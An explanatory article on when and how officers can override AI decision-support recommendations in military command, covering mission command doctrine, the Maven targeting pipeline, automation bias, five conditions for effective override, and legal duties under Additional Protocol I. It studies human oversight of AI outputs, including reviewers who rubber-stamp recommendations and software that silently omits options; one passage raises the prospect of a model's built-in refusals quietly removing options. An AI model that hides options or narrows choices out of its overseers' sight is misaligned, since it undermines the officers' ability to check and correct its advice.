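# Human override of AI decision support in delegated military command

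## Delegated command and AI decision support

In many armed forces, a superior states what an operation should achieve and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it, an approach called mission command. Some of these forces now also use AI decision-support systems, which analyse information and recommend targets, assessments or courses of action to a person who decides. That person may accept the system's recommendation or override the system, which means rejecting, changing or delaying a recommendation, or acting where the system made none. Subordinates in these forces are bound by the superior's purpose but not by the system's advice, and the two can conflict.

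### How an army delegates

The main American text is the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019). It still seems to be in force, since *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), an Army War College monograph from August 2026, takes its definition of mission command from the July 2019 edition. The manual also implements a NATO standardisation agreement on the command and control of allied land forces.

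In this doctrine, command is the lawful authority that an individual commander, rather than a headquarters, holds over subordinates through rank or assignment. Commanders serve at successive levels, or echelons, from a company of about a hundred soldiers, through a brigade of several thousand, to a corps of tens of thousands. Above the smallest units, each commander has a staff that gathers information, drafts plans and coordinates units on the commander's behalf. Staff used to do much of what AI now does in a headquarters.

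The U.S. Army justifies delegation on the grounds that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle or could keep up with them all, and that the subordinate on the spot often sees the situation better. Commanders therefore give subordinates a commander's intent, a short statement of why the operation is happening and what state of affairs should exist at its end. They prepare it personally, keep it to about a paragraph, and word it so that soldiers two echelons down can remember it without the order in front of them. The intent matters most when the plan has failed and nobody has sent a new one. It also sets the limits within which a subordinate may improvise.

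The commander builds a mission order around the intent. The order gives the tasks, their purpose and the minimum coordination needed, and leaves out the method. One of the Army's models is an April 1864 letter in which Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph E. Johnston's army and damage the Confederacy's war resources as far inland as he could. Grant proposed to "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but he still asked to see a plan, and Sherman sent one six days later.

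The Army expects subordinates to exercise disciplined initiative when an order no longer fits the situation. They follow the plan until the enemy does something unforeseen or an opportunity opens, then act within the commander's intent and report when they can. Doctrine requires this rather than merely permitting it. Before departing from an order, a subordinate should ask whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and whether the action serves the higher commander's intent. The subordinate calls first if there is time, but acts without calling if there is not, or if a fleeting opportunity leaves the matter in doubt. In July 1943, high winds scattered some 3,400 American paratroopers over Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups of them cut communications lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions they found, and defenders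 reported their strength at up to ten times the true figure.

Under detailed command, by contrast, the superior prescribes the method as well as the task, and a subordinate whose instructions stop making sense refers the problem upward. No army works wholly one way, and the U.S. Army varies the degree of control with the enemy, the risk, the legal ambiguity, and how well trained and trusted the unit is. An air assault needs precise timing while the helicopters fly and land, but much less once the troops are on the ground, and a pursuit needs little. This difference also matters when a commander overrides AI advice. A company commander who rejects a recommended route during a pursuit mostly affects the company, but the same rejection during a timed river crossing can leave other units stranded on the bank.

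### The German original

The U.S. Army traces mission command to the Prussian and German tradition of Auftragstaktik, roughly "mission tactics". In the Army's account, Napoleon's victory at Jena pushed Prussian officers into reform. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, August von Gneisenau and Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, looked for a way to command large armies spread over wide battlefields. Prussia tried the method in the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870, and Germany included it in its drill regulations of 1888. Moltke held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He also thought that a commander who keeps intervening takes on other people's work, and more of it than anyone could do.

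Historians object that modern armies idealise this past. The word Auftragstaktik became common only in the 1890s, during a quarrel among German officers, some of whom thought the idea would cause disorder. The American manual contains historical errors that lend the objection some support. It dates the battle of Jena to 1809 instead of 1806, calls the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 "Franco-Russian", and lists Moltke among the reformers who followed Jena, although he was a small child then.

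The historical examples used to support mission command are also selective, because armies that study only their feats will find initiative rewarded. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American generals such as William DePuy and Donn Starry looked to the way outnumbered German forces had fought on the Eastern Front in the Second World War, and later teaching cases included the German capture of the Belgian fort Eben-Emael in 1940 and the American armoured "thunder run" into Baghdad in 2003. But on the Eastern Front Hitler also repeatedly forbade his commanders to withdraw, which was contrary to Auftragstaktik. War Room, the Army War College's online journal, reports that officers studying at the college named bureaucratic garrison routines among the obstacles to mission command. Assessments of how AI affects delegated command should therefore use the delegation that armies practise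 day to day as their baseline, which is considerably less than Moltke's.

### What the software takes in and puts out

IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes tools that turn large volumes of data into recommendations for decision-makers across the chain of command. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) divide this work into six functions. A system ingests data, such as drone imagery, intelligence reports, fuel states and social media, and keeps a running knowledge base. It generates information for a particular user's needs and lets users build their own displays. It automates some of the steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending a target message. It also shares the knowledge base with other headquarters and connects to existing systems so users don't have to retype data.

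The display varies by echelon. In Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's examples, an air defender sees possible airborne threats and the friendly units able to intercept them. A corps fires officer, who coordinates artillery and missiles, sees likely threats in order of priority and the units best placed to engage each one. A logistics planner sees which units will probably run out of ammunition first. A combatant commander, who runs American forces across a region, sees unusual patterns in an adversary's behaviour, with a risk assessment and suggested responses. It is disputed whether sharing this information moves decisions up or down the chain of command.

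AI decision-support systems use several kinds of computation. Computer-vision models find and label objects in images. Ranking algorithms sort options by criteria such as distance or time. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, answer questions in plain language, summarise documents and draft possible courses of action.

Decision support stops at a recommendation, whereas an autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats the two separately for that reason, and within decision support it separates the processing of intelligence from the nomination of targets. The same machine can serve as decision support or as an autonomous weapon, depending on how people set it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that the American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis could engage incoming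 missiles and aircraft automatically as early as the 1980s, but only when operators had activated that mode. In practice, an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it also comes close to operating an autonomous weapon, even if the software is labelled decision support.

Ukraine's armed forces use a system called Delta, which gathers and sorts intelligence from many sources to support decisions, mostly about targets. Israel's armed forces have used systems called Gospel and Lavender for the same broad purpose.

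### One recommendation inside Maven

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the U.S. military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, which would imply roughly 80,000 users by May 2026.

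Suppose a drone passes over a missile launcher parked beside a warehouse. People have already influenced how the software will process the scene by choosing where the drone should look and which data feeds to connect. In 2024, U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, its intelligence staff also keep a database of thousands of potential targets and "no strike" lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. This is the earliest stage at which people can intervene, since a commander can send the drone elsewhere and an analyst can correct an old entry. If nobody notices that the warehouse has become a clinic, the error carries into every later step.

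Next, a computer-vision model processes the video and draws a yellow box around the launcher. An analyst looks at the same picture and confirms or rejects the label. The analyst can also mark a vehicle the model missed, which is harder because the boxes draw attention away from it.

A confirmed detection must go through further steps before it becomes a target. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, followed the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps through Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the corps developed its version of Maven. Soldiers practised identifying and locating objects, filtering them down to the lawful and valid targets, and ranking those by priority. Software can now do part of the ranking. The staff can remove an object from the list, move it down, or ask for another look before anyone goes further.

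Maven then pairs the target with a weapon. CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which an algorithm proposes aircraft or other strike assets and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. At Central Command, a specialist called a weaponeer matches munitions to targets and can pick an option that the algorithm ranked low, perhaps a smaller bomb because of the warehouse.

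The request goes up the chain of command to the person with authority over the strike, who approves it, rejects it, or waits. If that person approves, the order goes to a firing unit or an aircrew, who may see something on arrival that headquarters did not. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage from new imagery and store the result in Maven, where it informs the next recommendation.

In principle, then, a person can step in at every stage. The value of that depends on how many different people are involved and how much time each has. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Probasco describes that older process as full of inefficiencies and opportunities for error. But each transfer also gave someone new a chance to look at the target. A single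 interface from detection to strike order removes some of those chances unless the force deliberately restores them.

A recommended course of action takes a similar route. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop options. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned features, an analyst asked an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, received proposed courses of action, and advanced parts of the plan from the same screen. The analyst can question the assumptions behind the options, send them back, or write a different one, but has less to check them against than when comparing a yellow box with a photograph.

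### Speed in the 2026 war with Iran

Maven's largest reported use so far came in Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The language model inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

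According to CSIS, there were more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites a Central Command total of more than 13,000 by 9 April, or a little over 300 a day. One strike on the opening day hit a primary school in Minab. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, wrote in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI could reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds.

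A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this average does not measure how long reviewers had to consider each target. Many reviewers work in parallel, and Central Command's air tasking orders typically look two days ahead, so staffs could have examined many of the first day's targets well before the war. Maven also accounts for only part of the pace. Georgia Tech (2026) attributes the American performance to decades of trial and error in gathering intelligence, analysing targets and coordinating operations, on which the software builds.

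Officials often repeat that a targeting cell of about 20 people in Scarlet Dragon matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison also needs care, because Scarlet Dragon was an exercise and the invasion was a war. The Army's goal for decision speed is more informative. Probasco records that Army leaders want firing units to make a thousand high-quality decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people split those decisions equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

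The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed in Iran. The published figures include the number of targets struck but not the number of recommendations that people rejected, which would be the most useful figure for studying human override.

### Trusting a system too much or too little

At that pace, nobody can work through the raw data behind every recommendation, so people have to decide how far to rely on the software. One error is automation bias, which means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, as when an analyst confirms a blurred "launcher" because the software has already drawn a box around it. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when an officer stops using a detector after one embarrassing mistake even though it is still more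 accurate than the staff.

Both definitions include accuracy, which people tend to forget when they count acceptances. A staff that rejects half of a poor system's recommendations is not averse to algorithms. A staff that accepts 95 recommendations in 100 may be behaving sensibly if about 95 are right and the five it rejects are mostly the wrong ones.

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how often it is right. Because accuracy changes with conditions, trust should change with them too. Probasco recounts that during the development of Maven, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. They had the advantage of being able to check the algorithm's answers. Pfaff notes that when a model labels a vehicle as a tank, an operator can check the sensor data.

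Plans and judgements of enemy intent offer no such check. Nobody can know beforehand whether a recommended course of action will work, and the outcome does not settle whether the recommendation was sound. Pfaff argues that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. An officer can learn from a few hundred images how often a detector is wrong in fog, but may never have a comparable record for advice about what the enemy will do next.

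## What counts as an override

An override is a person's decision to reject, change or delay a recommendation, or to act where the system made none. If a recommendation expires unread in a busy officer's queue, nobody has overridden it, even though the outcome is the same as a rejection. The decision must also come in time to alter what happens. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, applies a similar test to civilian decisions on matters such as credit and jobs. Under its draft guidance in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), human involvement is meaningful only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision and while the person can still change it. The chance to override an air strike usually ends when the weapon leaves the aircraft, whereas a commander who has sent a convoy down a recommended road can still turn it round an hour later.

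### The forms of override

Suppose the software recommends an immediate strike with a 500-pound bomb on the missile launcher parked beside a warehouse. An officer who removes the launcher from the target list rejects the recommendation. An officer who keeps the target but chooses a smaller bomb changes it, and one who waits for another drone pass delays it. A delay can have the same effect as a rejection, because the launcher may drive away in the meantime.

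An officer can also pass the decision up to a commander with more authority or a wider view, which delays it. This counts as an override only if the officer could have approved the strike and chose not to. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose automatically sending ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a higher level. Under such a rule, an officer who passes a case on is following procedure and does not override the recommendation.

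An override is harder to recognise when the system has flagged nothing, because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with. An analyst nominates a second launcher, hidden under netting, that the software missed. A company commander sends trucks the long way round although the display shows no threat on the short road. Such actions count as overrides only when the system was supposed to cover the matter, or almost everything a headquarters does would count. For example, responding to enemy aircraft does not override a fuel-planning tool that shows none, because the tool is not meant to detect them.

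People can also correct a system without overriding any one recommendation. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone halts or modifies single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors performance over many cases and retrains or redesigns the system. The soldiers who helped Maven's developers with the algorithm disrupted by bad weather were doing systemic oversight. They improved later recommendations, but someone still had to deal with the bad ones already issued.

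### Questioning, disobeying and switching off

Questioning a recommendation means asking for its grounds before deciding, such as how old the image is, which sensor produced it, and what else the object could be. The officer may then accept the recommendation. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a pair of articles from the U.S. National Defense University, defines meaningful human involvement as the ability to "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override" a system's outputs, which also separates challenging from overriding. A question becomes an override when the officer delays the action to wait for the answer. Questions are the easiest check a headquarters has, and officers will probably ask fewer of them if it logs each one as an override.

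Overriding software is different from disobeying an order. Software has no authority to give orders, so a captain who rejects its recommended route to the river has not disobeyed anyone. A captain can even disobey by accepting a recommendation. If the brigade commander has forbidden movement east of a certain road and the recommended route runs east of it, the captain must override the software to obey the commander.

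Switching the system off is different from rejecting an output. The EU's AI Act, in the text given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and, separately, to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) records that the EU has postponed many of the high-risk duties to December 2027, but the distinction is just as useful in a headquarters. Staff who reject one recommendation still receive the others, whereas switching off a shared platform removes the good recommendations along with the bad and may also take away another unit's warning of incoming drones. If the stop button is the only control, people will put up with a lot of bad advice before they press it.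 Wei and Shu ask for staff to be able to reject an output while the rest of the workflow continues.

Article 14 also covers a decision not to use the system in a particular situation, as when a commander has the staff plan a river crossing by hand. This does not count as an override, because the system has made no recommendation for the commander to reject.

### Five conditions for an effective override

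An override is effective when the person making it has the authority, information, time, skill and protection to do so. Suppose a brigade headquarters' written procedure lets any targeting officer reject any recommendation. A lieutenant on the night shift sees a launcher on the screen and remembers a patrol mentioning that a clinic had moved into the warehouse.

If the lieutenant lacks authority, the screen may still have a reject button, but it only adds a comment that the strike cell is free to ignore. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call such choices "pseudo-options". Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that disregards the person's actions by default.

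Without further information, the lieutenant sees a yellow box, some coordinates and a priority score, but not the date of the image or the warehouse's entry in the no-strike database. The lieutenant then has only a half-remembered remark to weigh against the machine's output.

Even when the information exists, the lieutenant may not have time to get it. At the pace the Army is aiming for, the lieutenant would have little more than a minute, and reaching the patrol by radio might take ten minutes.

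Lack of skill is a separate problem. A lieutenant who has never learned to read thermal images, or who does not know that this model confuses tanker trucks with launchers, can study the right image for ten minutes and still miss the model's error.

Finally, a lieutenant who has everything else may still approve the strike if the last officer to delay a strike was wrong and lost their job within a week. All five versions have the same written procedure and end with the strike going ahead.

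The conditions can partly make up for one another. A trained analyst needs less time, and a good display can replace several radio calls, so no fixed number of seconds is enough in every case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and attack software, states that the time available has to exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. Where it cannot, the paper proposes removing the action from human review and letting the machine act within bounds that people set beforehand. This is more honest than requiring a review that nobody has time to carry out. For a strike, however, it would mean using an autonomous weapon, and a force that wants to do that should decide so openly.

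"Effective" here describes the person's position, not the result. If the lieutenant has all five conditions and rejects a genuine launcher, which then fires on friendly troops, the override was effective but wrong. Gaube and colleagues use the word differently, judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Theirs is the better measure of whether oversight is worth having, but a force can apply it only after a battle. Before the battle, the force can still check whether its officers have authority, information, time, skill and protection.

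### Comparison with accounts of meaningful human involvement

Many policies ask only for a "human in the loop", a phrase that places a person in a process without specifying what the person can do there. DiNapoli (2026) points out in *The End of the Loop* that the White House uses the phrase even in its policy on nuclear weapons. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that it creates a false sense of security, since putting someone in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk.

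American policy on autonomous weapons does not use the phrase, but it is no more specific. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term with no single level for every case. Annett and Giordano say the directive mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems, but its text is narrower. The directive covers only weapon systems, so on its face it does not apply to software that only makes recommendations.

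Other accounts break the idea into parts, and most of the five conditions appear in them under some name.

| Condition | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues | Annett and Giordano | ICO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Power to make a real difference to the outcome | Permission to intervene, and an intervention that is available | Ability to allow, challenge or override | Discretion and authority to alter the decision |
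| Information | Enough knowledge of the situation and of possible remedies | Relevant cues that are accessible and timely | Transparent outputs and an understanding of how the system produced them | Attention to the data and factors behind the decision |
| Time | Time pressure as an obstacle to knowledge and power | Time and effort as part of feasibility | Compressed deliberation as a risk, with mandatory checkpoints | Review while the person can still change the outcome |
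| Skill | A support for the other conditions | Expertise in the task | Technical fluency and cognitive discipline | Training and qualifications |
| Protection | Fear of having to justify an override as an obstacle | Reputational cost and willingness to act | Absent | Absent from the 2026 list |

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their definition. They reason that a competent person knows what to do and can do it, so a definition that requires knowledge and power already covers competence. The logic is sound, but a military force gives its officers information through a display and skill through months of training. A force that treats the two as one requirement may buy a better display when its officers need training to read the one they have.

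Their account also includes two things that the five conditions leave out. One is self-control, which an officer loses after twenty hours awake or during a shift so dull that attention wanders. The other is what they call fitting intentions, meaning that the officer wants to prevent harm. The five conditions make a good override possible, but an officer who is exhausted, or who badly wants the strike to happen, may meet all five and still let the clinic be hit.

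Protection is the condition most often left out or included in another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places it under authority, on the view that overseers have real authority only if overriding does not harm their careers. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to have both the authority to override and the confidence that nobody would penalise them for it. Keeping the two separate is better for armed forces, because a commander can grant authority in one line of an order, but officers learn whether they have protection by watching what happens to colleagues who have overridden the system.

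Sources also disagree about when a human has to be involved. Annett and Giordano accept involvement either at the point of decision or "through upstream design authority", so people who set a system's limits months earlier could count. The ICO rejects this for civilian decisions, arguing that designers work long before any particular case exists and cannot influence its outcome. The ICO's argument is the better one for override. An engineer can usefully program a system never to nominate hospitals, but will not be there when the system fails to recognise that a warehouse is being used as a clinic.

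In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object to the language of "control" because, they argue, it assumes that people will micromanage machines with low autonomy. They would rather have commanders direct capable machines much as they direct subordinates, by stating their intent and setting limits. The objection is strongest for robots that move and act by themselves and weaker for decision support, where the person weighs advice rather than steering a machine.

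### Four hard cases

Suppose a brigade commander has already endorsed the route that the software recommends, and a company commander thinks it is wrong. If the brigade commander passed it on with a note that it looked sensible, it is still a recommendation and the company commander can override it. If the brigade commander ordered the company to take it, the route is part of an order and its origin in software no longer matters. Rejecting it now means contesting the order, and the tests for disciplined initiative apply, including whether there is time to call first. (Legal duties to refuse an order also apply, whoever or whatever first suggested its content.)

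*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes John Boyd, an American air force colonel and strategist, who described the German idea of a mission as a contract. A superior who orders the software's route takes back some of the freedom that the contract gave the subordinate. The company commander must still think, because Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues note, describes disciplined initiative as a duty. If a bridge on the route is down, the company commander should report it, and the brigade commander can then override the software. On a shared screen, a green tick from brigade could mean an order, an opinion or a careless click. A subordinate who cannot find out which it is should treat it as an order.

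The second case is a standing procedure that requires officers to follow the system unless they have proof of error. Such a rule can be right. Kahn describes how the U.S. Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch and, in the words of the flight manual, to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring closely. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. Catapult launches are much alike, so the Navy can know from past launches how well the computer performs. Officers have no such record for advice about what an enemy brigade will do tomorrow, and they can't prove the advice wrong before they have to act on it.

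Rejecting a recommendation under this procedure is still an override, but it works only for errors that an officer can prove with the information and time available. The lieutenant who half-remembers a clinic cannot prove anything. Even a milder rule that requires a report after each override has some of this effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people under such a rule may hold back when they expect to have no good explanation. A procedure that required officers to give a reason, and allowed a short delay to look for proof, would keep most of the discipline without preventing overrides based on justified doubt.

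Ranked lists raise a different difficulty because they may omit the best option. Say the software offers three ways to cut a supply road but leaves out the best one, blocking a culvert, which two engineers could do overnight. An officer who picks the third option over the first has overridden the ranking. An officer who thinks of the culvert and chooses it has acted on an option the system did not offer. But an officer who never thinks of the culvert has made no decision about it, and will probably feel that the choice was free. Annett and Giordano write that early decision-support tools in military intelligence have already narrowed the options people perceive before any human review begins, though they give no figures.

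The civilian evidence is more concrete. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* examines employers who use automated scores in recruitment. Most believed that their managers made the decisions, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager trained to review everyone only glances at the "red" candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button. Those candidates were at least on the list, whereas a military option that the software has filtered out is harder to notice. Wei and Shu argue that the supplier of a commercial model can also change what it offers by building in refusals or updating it, which an officer might never suspect. Their argument is conceptual, prompted by the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the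 Pentagon over limits on military use, and they document no case of a missing option.

When the system presents a list of options, then, the information condition has to include what the system left out: how many options it discarded, by what criteria, and how to see them. Officers can also sketch their own options before looking at the system's. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case first partly countered the influence of the system's answer but also made the system less popular.

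The last case is an officer who examines every recommendation properly and approves them all. The officer never overrides the system but could have done so at any time, so the conditions for effective override were met. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* takes a harsher view, arguing that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing", even if the paperwork records a review.

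Which view is right depends on the system's error rate and the number of recommendations. If a system errs independently in 5% of cases, the chance that 20 recommendations contain no error is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so an unbroken run of approvals over one shift means very little. For 200 recommendations, the chance falls to about 1 in 28,000. Even a reviewer who can detect only half of the errors would have about a 1 in 160 chance of finding nothing to reject in 200. A long run of approvals is therefore good evidence against the officer, unless the system's error rate is far below 5% or its mistakes are of a kind that nobody could have seen at the time.

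The ICO asks for evidence of the scrutiny itself and tells organisations to record how the person was involved. In 2019 it warned that if reviewers routinely agree with the output and cannot show that they assessed it, the decision may legally count as solely automated. An officer who has really examined 200 recommendations will usually have left traces, such as questions to the analysts, extra drone passes and targets held for a second look. Holding a target delays the recommendation, so it is also an override, but a log that counts only rejections will omit it.

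## Who has the authority to override, and who answers for the result

A lieutenant who suspects that a warehouse beside a launcher is a clinic first needs the authority to override the AI's recommendation. A commander delegates that authority, and rules of engagement limit it. The law of armed conflict also applies, and no commander can waive it.

### Delegated authority and rules of engagement

An AI recommendation does not change an officer's authority. If a brigade commander has authorized a lieutenant to approve strikes on launchers, the lieutenant may approve a strike that the software ranked last and reject one that it ranked first. A lieutenant without that authority does not gain it when the software shows 98% confidence. U.S. Army doctrine lets commanders delegate authority but not their responsibility for what the command does. The lieutenant therefore answers for the decision,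 and the commander answers for choosing, training and instructing the lieutenant.

Rules of engagement are orders from a government or senior headquarters that state when and how its troops may use force. They can be stricter than the law but never looser. They might, for example, let a lieutenant approve a strike only if the staff expects no civilian deaths, and reserve every other strike for a general. If software produces that estimate, it also affects who decides. An estimate that is too low can leave the lieutenant to approve a strike that should have gone to the general, so it can be very useful for a junior officer to question it.

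### Verification, precautions and cancellation

The most detailed legal duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain, Germany and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but they are still bound by any of its rules that have become customary law. The Pentagon revised its law of war manual in July 2023 to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

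Under Article 57, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must first take every feasible step to confirm that the target is military. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The treaty sets no minimum number of sources or length of time for verification. A computer-vision label can contribute to verification, much as a radar return does, but an officer who relies on the label alone when a newer drone image is immediately available has not done everything feasible.

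Speed makes this duty harder to meet. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time to intervene. A force could reply that longer checks were not feasible. That is a good answer when a missile is on its way, but a poor one when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow and the only time pressure comes from the headquarters' own schedule.

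Those who plan or decide on an attack must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch the attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In the lieutenant's case these two duties matter more than verification, because the launcher remains a lawful target even with a clinic next door. But the staff must include the patients in their estimate of civilian harm, look for a smaller bomb or a better time, and give up the attack if the harm would still be excessive. The lieutenant, who half-remembers a clinic, therefore has reason to delay or change the recommendation before rejecting it.

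When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 also requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Software that ranks targets by importance alone does not do this, so somebody has to reorder the list.

Finally, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the attack would kill too many civilians. The treaty does not specify who must do this, so in principle the duty applies even to pilots and gun crews. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty binds only those with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend an attack. Switzerland entered a reservation limiting this duty and the preceding ones to commanders of a battalion or above, but withdrew it in 2005. The British reading is sensible, since nobody can be obliged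 to do the impossible, but it also means that a force can narrow the duty by giving junior officers no means to stop an attack. A force might do this by accident if it buys software whose reject button only adds a comment.

A lieutenant with the power to approve the strike is therefore bound by all of these duties, whatever the software recommends. An analyst who only confirms labels does not decide on the attack, but the person who does relies on the analyst for verification. If the analyst does not report a doubt, that person has to decide whether to approve the target with worse information than the headquarters had.

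### Unlawful orders

The duty to refuse an unlawful order applies to an AI recommendation only once a superior orders a subordinate to follow it. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime on orders can use those orders as a defense only if the law obliged the soldier to obey, the soldier did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order is manifestly unlawful if an ordinary person would find its illegality obvious, as with an order to shoot prisoners. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, and subordinates disobey at their own risk unless an order is patently illegal. German law gives subordinates more protection. Under the Soldiers Act, ignoring an order is not disobedience if the order violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, and a soldier must not obey an order if carrying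 it out would be a crime.

AI systems' errors are seldom manifest. An order to bomb a working hospital full of patients is obviously unlawful, but an order to bomb coordinates that a model has wrongly labelled "launcher" looks like any other order. The duty to refuse will therefore prevent few of these errors. It starts to matter when the lieutenant has found a photograph of the clinic and a superior who has seen it orders the building itself destroyed. If the superior is still targeting only the launcher, the question is whether the harm to the clinic would be excessive, and officers can honestly disagree about that. For most bad recommendations, a junior officer has to rely on asking questions, delaying and reporting, all of which are available long before refusal is.

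### Withholding force and using it

A strike usually needs several people to carry it out, so one person can stop it. The analyst has to confirm the target, the commander has to approve it, and the aircrew can still hold fire if they see children on the road. An officer normally needs no permission to withhold force against a recommendation, unless the strike has already been ordered.

An officer who wants to attack a target the software did not flag must meet the same conditions as for a recommended strike: the authority to approve that kind of target, verification, an estimate of civilian harm, and any higher approval required by the rules of engagement. The lack of a flag does not forbid the attack, but the officer must make the case for it without the system's help. Legal presumptions also favour holding back. Under the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian,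 and a house or school counts as civilian if there is doubt about whether the enemy is using it.

Self-defence is the main exception. American commanders have both the right and the obligation to defend their units, so a company under fire can shoot back without waiting for an AI system to confirm that its attackers are hostile.

Withholding force can also do harm, because a launcher that escapes can fire, and in air defence a minute's hesitation can kill a ship's crew. Those losses usually matter a great deal under the commander's intent, though little under the law of targeting, so an officer who keeps rejecting good targets may fail at the job without breaking any rule of war. The legal asymmetry between accepting and rejecting a recommendation mostly disappears when the decision does not involve force. A company commander who rejects one road to the river has to take another, and neither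 choice is legally safer.

### Lawful targets that nobody has to attack

Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, two scholars of international law, point out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them. A soldier who is asleep in barracks or retreating is generally a lawful target. Commanders have always left many such people alone, sometimes out of mercy or political prudence and often because they lacked the intelligence, bombs or staff hours to attack them. Shereshevsky and Shany argue that large numbers of AI-generated targets erode this restraint.

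The erosion can happen even if every target is correctly identified. When finding a target took a week, somebody had to decide whether it was worth the time, and in doing so also decided whether to kill. If software delivers 300 lawful targets each morning with weapons already paired to them, the staff only have to check each one for legal defects. They gradually stop asking whether they should strike a target and ask only whether they may, so a target that passes the check gets struck because nobody has a reason to remove it. Better accuracy would not help, since a perfect system would produce more lawful targets.

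One objection is that a long list can support restraint, because a commander with 300 options can choose the 20 that matter most and endanger civilians least. Another is that a government can write restraint into the rules of engagement, so that it would not depend on a tired reviewer's mood. The premise is also disputed. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in 2009 that even against a lawful target, the force used should not exceed what is actually necessary in the circumstances, which would make some restraint a legal requirement. The United States and many military lawyers reject that view.

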